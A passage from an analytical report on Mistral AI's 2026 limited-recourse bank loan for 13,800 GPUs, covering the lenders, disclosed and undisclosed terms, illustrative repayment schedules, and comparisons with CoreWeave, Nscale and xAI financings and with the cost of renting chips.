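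The banks outside state control probably made a commercial decision that public involvement made easier. They had their own money at risk, and nothing public shows that the state promised to protect it. The list of lenders doesn't show whether these banks would have lent without Bpifrance and La Banque Postale. The interest rate and the size of the public banks' shares would be much better evidence, since a rate well below what similar borrowers pay, or a very large public share, would point towards industrial policy.

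### The absence of American banks

European Business Magazine pointed out that no American bank took part, and counted six European lenders and one Japanese. This fits Mistral's message about European independence, and Mistral may have preferred it. But there is no evidence that Mistral turned American banks away, or that they considered the loan and declined.

There are more ordinary explanations. Mistral is a French company borrowing for a French site, and several of the lenders already knew it as a customer or shareholder. European banks and MUFG have also long lent to single projects such as power stations. About 87% of the loan is in dollars, but Mistral didn't need an American bank for that, since large banks elsewhere regularly lend in dollars.

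The lenders may change, because banks often sell parts of their loans to other lenders, sometimes without announcing it publicly. Unless the contract forbids it, an American bank or fund could end up holding some of Mistral's debt.

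## What are the terms, and how does a limited-recourse loan work?

Mistral, its banks and their lawyers have disclosed how much Mistral borrowed, in which currencies and under what type of loan, but not the interest rate or the repayment period. Laurent pointed out on the day of the announcement that the conditions were missing, and neither figure has so far appeared in later press coverage or French company notices. People in the market may know more, because specialist publications sell details of such deals to subscribers. One of these publications, Proximo, covered the loan a day after the announcement in *Mistral AI raises $830m for French data centre* (2026).

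### The disclosed and undisclosed terms

Most of the public information about the loan's terms comes from the two law firms, Gide and Linklaters. The two tranches Gide describes, one in dollars and one in euros, add up to the full announced amount.

| Term | What is known |
|---|---|
| Amount | About $720 million plus about €94 million |
| Type | Limited recourse |
| Purpose | Installation, operation and maintenance of 13,800 GPUs, including part of their purchase price |
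| Interest rate | Not found |
| Maturity (the date of the last repayment) and schedule | Not found |
| Collateral (what the banks can seize) | Not found, but a claim on the GPUs is very likely |
| Covenants (the borrower's promises about how it will run the project) | Not found |
| Guarantees from Mistral | Not found |
| Mistral's own contribution | Not found, but there probably was one |
| Hedging | Both law firms used specialists, but the contracts are not public |

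Mistral probably put in some of its own money, because banks rarely lend the full cost of a project. They want the owner to bear any losses first. If the banks lent 80% of the cost, the project would cost about $1,038 million and Mistral would have to put in $208 million. If they lent 70%, Mistral's share would be $356 million. Gide's word "contribute" fits such an arrangement but doesn't show what percentage the banks lent.

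General practice can fill some of the gaps in the table, but less reliably than for a power station or a toll road, because such loans for GPUs are new. Linklaters called this "bespoke" deal the first limited-recourse financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe. Law firms often promote their own work as pioneering, but a competitor also described the field as new. In Clifford Chance's briefing *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a partner in Paris said that contracts for AI computing had "no established market standard" because such deals hardly existed two years earlier.

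### Who owes the money?

A parent company usually separates a project from its other operations by setting up a new company for it. The project company buys the equipment, signs the contracts and borrows the money, and it has no other business. If the project fails, its lenders normally cannot claim the parent's other assets. The project's equipment is also normally safe from the parent's creditors if the parent gets into trouble elsewhere. Lawyers call this separation ring-fencing. The American neocloud CoreWeave, for example, borrowed $2.6 billion in August 2026 through a company named CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, as Global Data Center Hub reported in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026).

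Mistral owns at least one company that would suit this purpose. *Annonce n° 1957* (2026), published in BODACC, France's official bulletin of company notices, records the creation of Mistral Compute 9, with a single shareholder, one euro of capital and Arthur Mensch as president. The company started business on 19 January 2026. Its stated purpose includes buying, renting out, installing and maintaining computer hardware for AI, such as GPUs, and selling cloud services.

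A second notice appeared on 18 March, 12 days before Mistral announced the loan. According to BODACC's *Annonce n° 1613* (2026), Mistral Compute Holding had replaced Mensch as president. In this kind of finance, a holding company often owns the project company and pledges its shares in it to the banks. If the borrower defaults, the banks can then sell the project as a whole.

Mistral Compute 9 is a plausible borrower, since the dates and stated purpose fit the loan well, but the evidence is too thin to be sure. Neither notice mentions the banks, Eclairion or Bruyères-le-Châtel. The number in the company's name suggests that Mistral may have set up several such companies, and Mistral was also planning data centers in Sweden and at Les Ulis. Gide wrote that the banks made the loan available to "Mistral AI", which could mean the parent company or be shorthand for the group.

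If the parent company borrowed the money itself, the banks could still have agreed to claim only certain assets and accounts. This would ring-fence the GPUs less securely for the banks, since the chips would belong to a company with many other activities and creditors.

### What Mistral may still be liable for

Recourse is a lender's right to demand repayment from a particular person or company. Under an ordinary company loan, Mistral would owe the banks the full amount whatever happened to the GPUs. Under a non-recourse loan, the banks could claim only the project's assets. A limited-recourse loan is similar, but the parent company remains liable for some specific things.

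Suppose the project stopped paying when it still owed $300 million, and the banks recovered $200 million from the equipment and contracts. Mistral would have to pay the remaining $100 million under an ordinary loan, but under a limited-recourse loan the banks would lose any part of it that Mistral had not promised to cover.

Parent companies commonly make several such promises. They agree to pay their share of the project's cost, and often to cover overruns until the equipment has passed its tests. They also remain liable if they gave the banks false information. Some provide a guarantee up to a fixed amount. Clifford Chance reported that lenders to GPU projects may get guarantees from companies that back the project's obligations. Linklaters' word "limited" suggests that Mistral made at least one of these promises, and it may have made all of them.

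In a typical limited-recourse loan, the parent company is responsible for delays until tests show that the equipment works as planned. If Mistral promised to cover costs until then, the promise would have mattered most in the first months, because the banks signed before the project could repay them from its own income. If Bruyères-le-Châtel opened late, Mistral's liability probably lasted longer.

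If a separate company owns the GPUs, Mistral will also have to pay that company for computing time, since it will train its own models on them. The banks would want a long contract that commits Mistral to those payments. They would then depend on Mistral's ability to pay even though Mistral had not guaranteed the loan.

This could make the loan much less "limited" in practice than its name implies. If Mistral uses most of the GPUs itself, the banks have in effect lent to Mistral, with better collateral. If outside customers use most of them under firm contracts, the loan is closer to conventional project finance. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *KEEP THE "INFRA" IN AI INFRA* (2026), a law firm's article on lending for computing, argues that the label on a loan generally matters less than who bears which risk. It is impossible to tell where this loan falls between the two cases without seeing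 the contracts.

A limited-recourse loan protects the rest of Mistral's business and leaves it freer to borrow for other projects. The banks get a claim on the project's equipment and income ahead of Mistral's other creditors, and they normally charge more for the added risk.

That risk is considerable. The European Investment Bank's public notice on its separate, proposed loan to Mistral, *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026), attributes low European investment in AI computing partly to uncertainty about future demand and about how long the equipment will remain economically useful. The banks have taken on part of this risk, which in an ordinary loan would fall mainly on Mistral.

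### Claims on the chips and the contracts

Banks protect themselves in a limited-recourse loan by taking security, a legal right to take over or sell particular assets if the borrower defaults. The security typically covers everything the project has, including the GPUs and network equipment, the bank accounts and the income from customer contracts, as well as the shares in the project company. None of this has been confirmed for Mistral's loan, but it would be strange for seven banks to give up most of their claims on the parent without getting strong claims on the project.

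In France, lenders can take a pledge over equipment that stays with the borrower, and they register the pledge so that other creditors know about it. If the banks took such a pledge over the GPUs, the register entry should name the company that owns them, which would help identify the borrower.

The chips alone would be awkward collateral because they depend on Eclairion's site, power and cooling. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argues that a lender should therefore treat the whole working system as the asset, including the power, the software rights, the customer contracts and an operator who can keep the chips in use.

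For this reason, lenders usually sign direct agreements with the project's most important suppliers and customers. Under such an agreement, Eclairion would promise to warn the banks if Mistral fell behind on its rent and to give them time to pay the arrears themselves (a cure right). It would also let the banks bring in another tenant on the same terms (a step-in right). Without the agreement, Eclairion might be able to end the lease while the banks were still deciding what to do with about 192 racks of GPUs.

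The banks would appoint another company to run the cluster, and it would need the passwords, the maintenance contracts and the right to use the software. Replacing Mistral would be harder than replacing the operator of a solar farm. A new operator could rent out the bare GPUs fairly easily, but could not offer Mistral's managed services without Mistral's software and staff. A French court can stop creditors from seizing an insolvent company's assets while it looks for a way to save the business, so banks want rights they can use before a court intervenes.

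Clifford Chance described security over GPUs as "belt and braces", an additional protection at an early stage of the market. Whether customers have to pay matters more. Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for reserved capacity even if it does not use it. But the customer may have the right to pay less, or to leave, if the GPUs are unavailable too often, and these deductions can reduce income that looked certain. Clifford Chance therefore recommends monitoring the service continuously. If performance falls below an agreed level, the lenders can stop lending or demand early repayment.

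Some lenders are also protected by the chip manufacturer, which promises to cover part of the rental income if customers do not pay. No public evidence shows that Nvidia did this for Mistral. However, according to Gide's announcement, the data center "will notably be made available to Nvidia in relation to the Nvidia Blackwell Architecture", an odd phrase that could suggest some commitment.

The phrase probably means that the data center will use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although read literally it makes Nvidia a user of the site. Linklaters names only Mistral and its clients as users, and it would have had every reason to mention Nvidia, because such a rich paying customer would make the loan much safer. Still, the literal reading is not far-fetched, as Clifford Chance reported that Nvidia had leased back chips from Lambda, a cloud provider in which it had invested.

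### An illustrative repayment schedule

Mistral's actual payments can't be calculated without the missing terms, but an example can show their rough size. The example assumes that Mistral borrowed the whole $830 million on one day, at a fixed interest rate of 7%, and repays it in five equal annual payments. The five-year term is at least realistic, since CoreWeave's August 2026 loan, which MUFG's parent group helped to arrange, runs for about that long.

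The standard formula for equal payments is:

annual payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where *r* is the interest rate and *n* the number of payments. With 7% and five payments, Mistral would pay about $202.4 million a year. Each payment first covers the interest on what is still owed, and the rest reduces the debt:

| Year | Interest ($ million) | Principal repaid ($ million) | Still owed ($ million) | Still owed per GPU |
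|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1 | 144.3 | 685.7 | $49,700 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 154.4 | 531.2 | $38,500 |
| 3 | 37.2 | 165.2 | 366.0 | $26,500 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 176.8 | 189.2 | $13,700 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 189.2 | 0 | $0 |

The payments total $1,012 million, of which $182 million is interest. The last column shows roughly how much the banks would need to recover for each GPU, from a sale or from new customers, to avoid a loss if the project failed. After two years, that would be about $38,500.

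A lender can also express the payments as a cost per hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 13,800 GPUs provide about 120.9 million GPU-hours:

$202.4 million ÷ 120.9 million ≈ $1.67 per GPU-hour

No operator sells every hour, because some GPUs are always broken, under maintenance or waiting for work. If the project earns money for 80% of the hours, it needs $2.09 from each of them just to pay the banks. Its revenue also has to cover electricity, rent to Eclairion, staff, repairs and any return on the money Mistral itself put in.

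The repayment period affects these figures more than the interest rate does, at least within a plausible range:

| Interest rate | Years | Annual payment ($ million) | Total interest ($ million) | Cost per GPU-hour if all hours are sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 192 | 129 | $1.59 |
| 7% | 5 | 202 | 182 | $1.67 |
| 9% | 5 | 213 | 237 | $1.77 |
| 7% | 4 | 245 | 150 | $2.03 |
| 7% | 6 | 174 | 215 | $1.44 |

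At 7% interest, shortening the loan by one year adds about $43 million to each annual payment, while raising the rate by two percentage points adds only about $11 million. A longer loan therefore helps Mistral by spreading the cost over more years of income, but it leaves the banks more exposed to a fall in the value of the chips.

The real loan probably differs from this example. Projects often pay their lenders every three or six months, and start repaying only once the equipment is running. They may also draw the money in stages as the equipment arrives. If Mistral had drawn everything at the end of March 2026 at the assumed 7%, and the GPUs had started running at the end of June, it would have owed about $14.5 million of interest before the project earned anything.

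### Who gets paid first

In most limited-recourse loans, the project cannot simply spend its income as it likes. Its customers pay into an account over which the banks have rights, and the loan contract sets the order in which money leaves it. Bankers call this order the waterfall. For a project like Mistral's, it would probably look like this:

1. Taxes and the costs of keeping the GPUs running, such as electricity, rent, staff and repairs.
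2. Interest and fees to the banks, together with regular payments on hedging contracts.
3. Repayment of principal.
4. Money to fill up the reserve accounts.
5. Whatever is left, to Mistral.

The project pays its running costs before it pays the banks, because GPUs earn nothing without power and cooling. The banks usually approve a budget for these costs so that the parent cannot take money out of the project by charging it inflated fees. This matters when one company owns the project, runs it and buys from it, as Mistral may do here.

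The main reserve typically holds enough for six months of loan payments, or about $101 million in the example above. The parent may supply this money, a bank may provide a letter of credit instead, or the loan itself may fund the reserve at the start. If Mistral's loan funded its reserve, about an eighth of the $830 million would be held there rather than spent on chips. Projects with equipment that ages quickly may also keep a second reserve for repairs or replacements.

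Before the parent can take any money out, the project normally has to pass a test based on its debt service coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = cash available to pay lenders ÷ debt service due in the same period

Debt service means interest plus principal. A ratio of 1.0 means the project has exactly enough to pay it. Loan contracts usually set a level at which the parent stops receiving money, and a lower level at which the lenders can declare a default.

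For an example, assume that the GPUs bring in $350 million a year and cost $90 million to run, both of which are invented figures. This leaves $260 million to pay the banks:

$260 million ÷ $202.4 million ≈ 1.28

If the contract let Mistral withdraw money when the ratio was above 1.20, Mistral could take the remaining $57.6 million, provided the reserves were full. If income fell by 10%, to $315 million, and running costs stayed the same, $225 million would be available to pay the banks and the ratio would drop to 1.11. The project could still pay its debts in full, but the $22.6 million left over would have to stay in its accounts, so Mistral would receive nothing.

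The banks look at forecasts of this ratio as well as past results. A project may easily cover its loan payments today even though its biggest contract is about to end. A test based on a forecast for the next year gives the banks a reason to keep cash in the project before that customer leaves. Future income is fairly predictable if the contract runs as long as the loan, but if it ends earlier, the forecast depends on a guess about what computing time on an older chip will sell for.

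### Interest rates and the dollar

Gide lists specialists in hedging, and Linklaters' team included three people who worked on derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on a particular price, and a hedge is one that pays out when that price moves against its owner. Since both sides used specialists, the banks and Mistral almost certainly discussed hedging, and the loan probably requires it. It is unclear whether any hedges cover interest rates, currencies or both.

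Interest is the more likely subject. Banks usually charge a market rate that changes regularly, plus a fixed margin. For dollar loans, the market rate is normally SOFR, which measures the cost of borrowing overnight against US government bonds. For euro loans, it is normally Euribor, which measures what large banks pay to borrow from each other and from other institutions. If the dollar tranche works this way, a rise of one percentage point in SOFR would add about $7.2 million to Mistral's first-year interest.

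An interest-rate swap removes most of this uncertainty. The project agrees to pay a bank a fixed rate and receives the market rate in return. Suppose the loan's interest rate is SOFR plus 3% and the swap's fixed rate is 4%. If SOFR is 5%, the project pays its lenders 8%, receives 5% from the swap and pays 4% into it, for a net rate of 7%. If SOFR drops to 2%, the project pays its lenders 5%, receives 2% and still pays 4%, so the net rate is still 7%. Mistral would lose the benefit of falling rates but could plan its payments.

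The swap has to shrink as the loan does. Otherwise, the part of the swap that exceeds the loan would be a bet on interest rates. Ending the swap can also be expensive. If the project repaid its loan early after rates had fallen, it would have to compensate the bank for the higher fixed payments it would no longer receive.

Most of the loan is in dollars, although most of Mistral's revenue comes from Europe. This is probably because Nvidia prices its chips in dollars, so Mistral could pay for them without first converting euros. Used GPUs and computing time also sell largely in dollars worldwide, so the debt is in the same currency as the money the banks could recover if they had to sell or rent out the equipment.

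If the dollar tranche paid only for hardware, it would come to about $52,000 per GPU, compared with $60,000 for the whole loan. The €94 million could then cover costs in France, such as installation, cabling and rent. But the split could equally reflect which currencies the banks preferred to lend.

Dollar debt creates a currency risk if the project earns euros. Repaying the dollar tranche at the assumed 7% over five years would take about $176 million a year. With the euro at $1.15, Mistral needs €153 million to pay that. It would need €167 million if the euro fell to $1.05, or about €140 million if it rose to $1.25.

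Mistral could protect itself with forward contracts, which fix the exchange rate now for dollars it will buy later. It could also use a cross-currency swap, in which it pays a bank in euros and receives the dollars it owes its lenders. Both would cost money, and the project would need them only to the extent that its customers pay in euros. If Mistral sells most of its computing time in dollars, swapping the debt into euros would create a currency mismatch between its income and its debt.

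## How does the loan compare with other loans for AI chips?

Mistral and its banks have not published terms such as the loan's interest rate and repayment dates, but some other companies that borrowed to buy AI chips have published theirs. CoreWeave, an American neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out GPUs), is the best source because its shares are listed in the United States, where public companies must report large loans to the securities regulator. It has borrowed against GPUs since 2023. In 2026 it took out three such loans in under five months, and the differences in their terms show fairly clearly what lenders worry about.

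### Five deals from 2025 and 2026

The CoreWeave loans are delayed-draw term loans, so the borrower takes the money in stages, as the chips arrive, until a set date. CoreWeave disclosed the terms in two notices to the regulator, the *Form 8-K* (2026) of 31 March and the *Form 8-K* (2026) of 18 May, and in its August announcement (2026). TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) adds details of the August guarantee.

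The other two deals are less well documented. In February 2026 the British AI cloud company Nscale signed a delayed-draw loan for GPUs in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the United Kingdom (Nscale, 2026). Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, buys GPUs and leases them to a subsidiary of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Fortune, 2026). xAI's part of the deal is a lease, but Valor set out to borrow money for the chips.

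| Deal | Amount | Interest | Final repayment | Who uses the chips | Parent guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 | Meta | Only for "bad acts" |
| CoreWeave, May 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.50% | November 2031 | Two large customers without investment-grade ratings | Full |
| CoreWeave, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.50% | September 2031 | AI, financial and technology companies | Full |
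| Nscale, February 2026 | $1.4 billion | Not found | Not found | Several customers | Not found |
| Valor for xAI, October 2025 to April 2026 | Nearly $20 billion in lease payments | Not found | Not found | xAI | SpaceX guarantees the lease payments |

In all three CoreWeave loans, a separate subsidiary borrows the money, and the lenders have a claim on nearly everything it owns. For the March and May loans, a holding company also pledged its shares in the subsidiary. The March borrower is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, and its holding company is CCAC VIII Holdco. Mistral Compute 9 and Mistral Compute Holding follow the same pattern, which makes it a little more likely that one of Mistral's numbered companies borrowed from the seven banks.

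*Nvidia-backed Nscale secures $1.4bn chip loan* (Pratty, 2026) reports that Nscale's lenders have a claim on the GPUs that the loan pays for. Valor owns its GPUs outright and could presumably take them back if xAI stopped paying.

### What makes a loan expensive

The margin on CoreWeave's loans doubled between March and May, from 2.25 to 4.50 percentage points. The parent company was the same, and MUFG, one of Mistral's lenders, helped to lead both loans. The main difference was the customers. The March loan was backed by Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Moody's rated it A3, well within investment grade, the range for debt that rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default. The May loan was to serve two large customers without investment-grade ratings, according to CoreWeave's announcement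 (2026), and Moody's rated it Ba2, five steps lower.

The lenders also demanded more protection in May than in March. In March, CoreWeave guaranteed the loan only against specified "bad acts", which in such contracts usually means acts such as fraud or improperly taking money out of the project. The March loan is therefore the closest published match for Mistral's limited-recourse loan, at least in form. In May, CoreWeave had to guarantee the whole debt, and the minimum debt service coverage ratio rose from 1.15 to 1.35. The invented project in the previous section has a ratio of 1.28, which would have met the March minimum but not the May one.

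CoreWeave paid much more to borrow in May with a full parent guarantee than in March with almost none, even though such a guarantee should make a loan cheaper. Its lenders evidently valued Meta's promise to pay far more than CoreWeave's.

Shorter customer contracts also seem to raise the margin lenders charge. In CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type, the contracts ran at least until the loan was due. The contracts behind the August loan average about three years, while the loan runs for five, so CoreWeave will have to renew them or find new customers. The August loan had the same ratings, guarantee and minimum coverage ratio as the May loan, but its margin was one percentage point higher. Some of that difference may be due to the different customers or a change in the market, so it is only a rough price for the risk that customers leave before the debt is repaid. A borrower can still owe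 much of the loan when three-year contracts end. In the five-year example in the previous section, Mistral would owe 44% of it at that point.

The borrower's own credit matters more when the contracts are weaker. CoreWeave said the fixed-rate part of the March loan cost about 5.9%, made up of a margin of two percentage points and a US government bond yield of about 3.9%. At the same yield, the May loan would cost about 8.4% and the August loan about 9.4%, though these figures are approximate because market rates will have moved after March.

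In April CoreWeave also sold ordinary notes at 9.75%, backed only by its general promise to pay. The March lenders charged almost four percentage points less than that. The August lenders charged nearly as much as the note investors, even though they had GPUs as collateral and a guarantee from CoreWeave. This suggests that chips alone do little to lower a loan's interest rate.

Nscale's loans suggest that an unprofitable company can borrow as if it were a safe one when the companies backing its project are rich enough. Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Two months later, Nscale (2026) announced two loans for American sites, of up to $1.85 billion and $1.2 billion, both with investment-grade ratings. The larger loan is for a site in Texas where Microsoft is to use about 104,000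 GB300s and where Nvidia guarantees Nscale's rent, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*.

### How much of the hardware the loan covers

Lenders are also safer if they finance a smaller share of the hardware's cost. If they lend 50%, they lose money in a forced sale only if the chips have lost more than half their value. If they lend 80%, a fall of just over 20% is enough. The published terms of these deals don't include the percentage, and neither do Mistral's.

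The size of a loan is a poor substitute, as Nscale's two American loans show:

| Site | Loan | Power | Loan per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale, Texas | $1.85 billion | 275 MW | $6.7 million |
| Nscale, North Carolina | $1.2 billion | 40 MW | $30 million |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | $830 million | 44 MW | $18.9 million |

If the Texas loan covers all 104,000 GB300s, it provides about $17,800 per GPU, compared with the roughly $60,000 per GPU that Mistral borrowed. Nscale could not buy and install a GB300 for that amount, so it must have other funding, such as money from shareholders, other loans or advance payments from Microsoft. The North Carolina loan is much larger relative to its site, although part of it pays for refitting the building.

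Mistral's banks may therefore have more money at risk per chip than Nscale's lenders in Texas. But Mistral's loan also covers installation, operation and maintenance, so a higher amount per chip wouldn't show that the banks lent a dangerously high percentage of the cost.

It is more useful to compare each loan with the value of the borrower's customer contracts. The Meta contracts are worth at least 2.2 times CoreWeave's March loan. To match that ratio, Mistral would have needed contracts worth about $1.86 billion, or $371 million a year over five years. That yearly sum is nearly as much as the annual recurring revenue of Mistral's entire business in February 2026, when Mistral Compute had barely any outside customers. Mistral's banks are therefore very unlikely to have relied on outside contracts as much as CoreWeave's lenders relied on Meta's.

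### Where Mistral fits

Mistral's loan resembles CoreWeave's March loan on paper, but Mistral, as a main user of the chips, is in a position closer to xAI's. CoreWeave's lenders depend on two separate companies, CoreWeave as the operator and Meta as the customer. If CoreWeave failed, Meta would probably still want the computing time, and the lenders could bring in another operator to provide it. If Mistral failed, the project would lose both its operator and one of its main users.

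Some prospective lenders were wary of this kind of risk at xAI. When Valor was seeking up to $12 billion, they wanted repayment within three years and a cap on the amount borrowed, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Outlook Business' *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B*. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, now guarantees the lease payments. Fortune took the guarantee as a sign that xAI could not have obtained the financing on its own credit, and noted that xAI was paying 12.5% on some of its secured notes. This interpretation fits the April lease best, since Valor signed the first two leases while xAI was still a separate company.

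Although Valor bought the chips, SpaceX recorded one Valor lease as $4.5 billion of debt, as Pau and Weinberg (2026) reported in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year*. If a separate Mistral company owns the GPUs and Mistral has promised to pay it for computing time, Mistral is in much the same position as xAI, whatever the legal form.

Mistral was probably a safer borrower than xAI, mainly because it borrowed much less. It had sold €1.7 billion of shares six months earlier, more than twice the value of the loan, so lenders could rely to some extent on its own promise to repay.

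An older CoreWeave loan may be the best guide to how lenders price an AI developer's promise to pay. In July 2025, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for a contract with OpenAI, at SOFR plus 4% and with final repayment in August 2030. MUFG helped lead that loan and Crédit Agricole took part, so two of the groups lending to Mistral already had experience with this kind of deal. But OpenAI was much larger than Mistral, and the chips' user and operator were again separate companies.

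The limited recourse in Mistral's loan is harder to explain. In 2026 CoreWeave's lenders gave up a full parent guarantee only when Meta was the customer. Mistral's banks accepted limited recourse although nobody has named a comparable customer. Mistral may have a strong customer that it has not announced, or it may have paid for an unusually large part of the hardware itself. The most likely explanation is that Mistral committed to buy computing time from the project over the long term, which would give the lenders much of the protection of a guarantee.

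### Was it the first loan of its kind in Europe?

Nscale announced a $1.4 billion loan for GPU clusters in four European countries on 12 February 2026, more than six weeks before Mistral's loan. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* called it "one of the largest" private credit deals for AI hardware in Europe, which suggests there had been others.

Linklaters' claim is narrower because it covers only "limited recourse" financing. Whether it is true depends on whether Nscale's lenders can demand repayment from the parent company, which Nscale did not address in its announcement. Latham & Watkins advised some of the investors, and its *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing* (2026) describes the loan as "backed by GPUs". But a loan can have both GPUs as collateral and a full parent guarantee, as CoreWeave's did in May.

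Nscale's main lenders were investment funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx, while Mistral borrowed from banks. Nscale's loan also covers several clusters, including some that did not yet have customers. Mistral's loan is for a single site, as in conventional project finance. Linklaters presented it as a milestone for "the European project finance market".

Mistral may also have been the first to spend a substantial amount of borrowed money on chips. Nscale's total debt was $137.4 million at the end of June 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Dina cited, so it could have drawn at most about a tenth of its $1.4 billion loan by then. It is not known when Mistral first drew on its loan.

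Fluidstack's agreement with Macquarie to finance GPUs for European AI laboratories is another possible predecessor, but there is no evidence that it led to a limited-recourse loan in Europe before Mistral's. Latham & Watkins (2026) later advised Nscale on a $790 million project finance loan for a data center in Narvik, Norway. The lenders included Nordic banks and Norway's public export credit agency. Unlike Mistral's loan, Nscale's pays for the data center itself.

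Linklaters' claim is therefore plausible if it means the first bank loan to a single GPU project with limited claims on the parent company. The claim would be false without the words "limited recourse". The terms of Nscale's loan are undisclosed and could still disprove it.

### Which terms are plausible for Mistral?

The comparison supports a range for each of Mistral's main terms. All of these are inferences from other companies' loans:

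| Term | Plausible range for Mistral |
|---|---|
| Margin over the market rate | 3 to 5.5 percentage points |
| Total interest on the dollar tranche, if fixed in March 2026 | About 7% to 9.5% |
| Final repayment | Four to six years after signing, so 2030 to 2032 |
| Minimum debt service coverage ratio | 1.15 to 1.35, probably near the top |
| Support from the parent | More than a "bad acts" guarantee, less than a full one |

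The margin on Mistral's loan should be higher than the 2.25 percentage points CoreWeave paid with Meta as its customer, because Mistral was not yet three years old and had no comparable contract. It could be as high as the 5.5 points on CoreWeave's August loan, since Mistral's banks also have to worry about who will use the chips later and have weaker claims on the parent company. But several of the banks knew Mistral well and had reasons to want more business from it, and one was a shareholder, so a margin between 4 and 5 points is most likely.

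The best guess for the repayment period of Mistral's loan is five years. All four CoreWeave loans run for five to six years. Some of xAI's prospective lenders wanted to be repaid in three years, but Mistral would have found it very hard to repay a loan that short from the project's income.

At 8.5% over five years, with equal annual payments on the whole $830 million, Mistral would pay about $211 million a year, only about $8 million more than in the 7% example. At the extremes, a six-year loan at 7% would cost $174 million a year, or $1.44 per GPU per hour, while a four-year loan at 9.5% would cost $259 million a year, or $2.14 per GPU per hour.

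Given this range, public support through industrial policy would be a likely explanation for an interest margin well below 3 percentage points, unless Mistral has a very strong customer that it has not named or gave the banks much more protection than "limited recourse" suggests.

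## Why borrow to own chips rather than rent them or sell shares?

With the loan, Mistral chose to own GPUs rather than keep renting them, and to pay for most of them by borrowing rather than selling more shares. These decisions are separate, because a company can also buy chips with its shareholders' money, or sign a rental contract so long that it works much like a debt.

### What an hour on Mistral's own GPUs costs

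Cloud providers charge by the hour, so a comparison needs an hourly cost for GPUs that Mistral owns. The owner adds up a year's costs and divides them by the hours for which it really uses each GPU:

cost per used GPU-hour = (yearly loss of value + financing + rent + electricity + staff and repairs) ÷ hours used in the year

Mistral's purchase price is not public, so this illustration uses market prices. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) reports, from purchase orders, a price of just under $5 million for a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs, or about $69,000 per GPU. Getting a rack running in an existing data center raised the total to $5.68 million, or $79,000 per GPU. These were small orders, and large buyers pay less, but the total excludes storage and the main switches that connect the racks to each other. For the older GB200, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated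 that networking, storage and other items raised the cost of a rack from $3.1 million to about $3.9 million.

Analysts' estimates for a GB300 rack range from $3.7 million to $6.5 million, or $51,000 to $90,000 per GPU, according to Spheron (2026), a company that rents out GPUs. At the low end, the $60,000 that Mistral borrowed per GPU would have covered the full price.

If each GPU costs $80,000, including its share of the network, the 13,800 GPUs would cost about $1.1 billion. The loan would cover 75% of that, and Mistral would have to find the other $274 million.

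It also assumes that Mistral uses the chips for five years and then sells them for $10,000 each, and that the money invested costs 10% a year. Mistral would pay that rate on average if the banks charged 8.5% on the three quarters they lent and shareholders expected a 14.5% return on the rest.

Running costs include colocation, which Data Gravity put at about $318,000 per rack per year, or $4,420 per GPU. Wholesale rents like this usually exclude electricity, so it is added separately, at an assumed price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts power use at 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment and cooling. The $2,000 per GPU for staff and repairs is a guess, and comes to $27.6 million a year for the whole cluster.

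| Cost per GPU | Per year |
|---|---|
| Loss of value ($80,000 minus $10,000, over five years) | $14,000 |
| Financing | $5,470 |
| Colocation | $4,420 |
| Electricity | $1,860 |
| Staff and repairs | $2,000 |
| Total | $27,750 |

The cost comes to $3.17 per GPU for every hour of the year, whether or not anyone uses it. If Mistral uses the GPU 80% of the time, each hour of use costs $3.96. At 60%, it costs $5.28.

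Data Gravity's estimates were lower, at $2.88 at 80% and $3.84 at 60%, mainly because they left out interest. SemiAnalysis estimated $2.31 for the largest cloud companies, which buy in much greater volume. Mistral therefore can't assume it produces computing time as cheaply as the companies it would otherwise rent from.

The hourly cost depends most on the purchase price, rising by about $0.30 for every additional $10,000 per GPU. It would rise by $0.19 if the chips were worthless after five years, and by $0.21 if the price of electricity doubled.

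### Rental prices in 2026

Rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, rose and then fell sharply in 2026. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) recorded the rise early in the year. The autumn figures come from Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company that collected other providers' list prices, and from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which followed market prices. Most of these figures are for the B300, a close relative of the GB300 that providers usually install in servers of eight GPUs instead of racks of 72.

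| Date | What providers offered | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Blackwell GPUs | $2.75 |
| Two months later | Blackwell GPUs | $4.08 |
| October 2026 | B300, on demand | $7.10 to $17.80 |
| 28 November 2026 | B300, market price | $10.85 |

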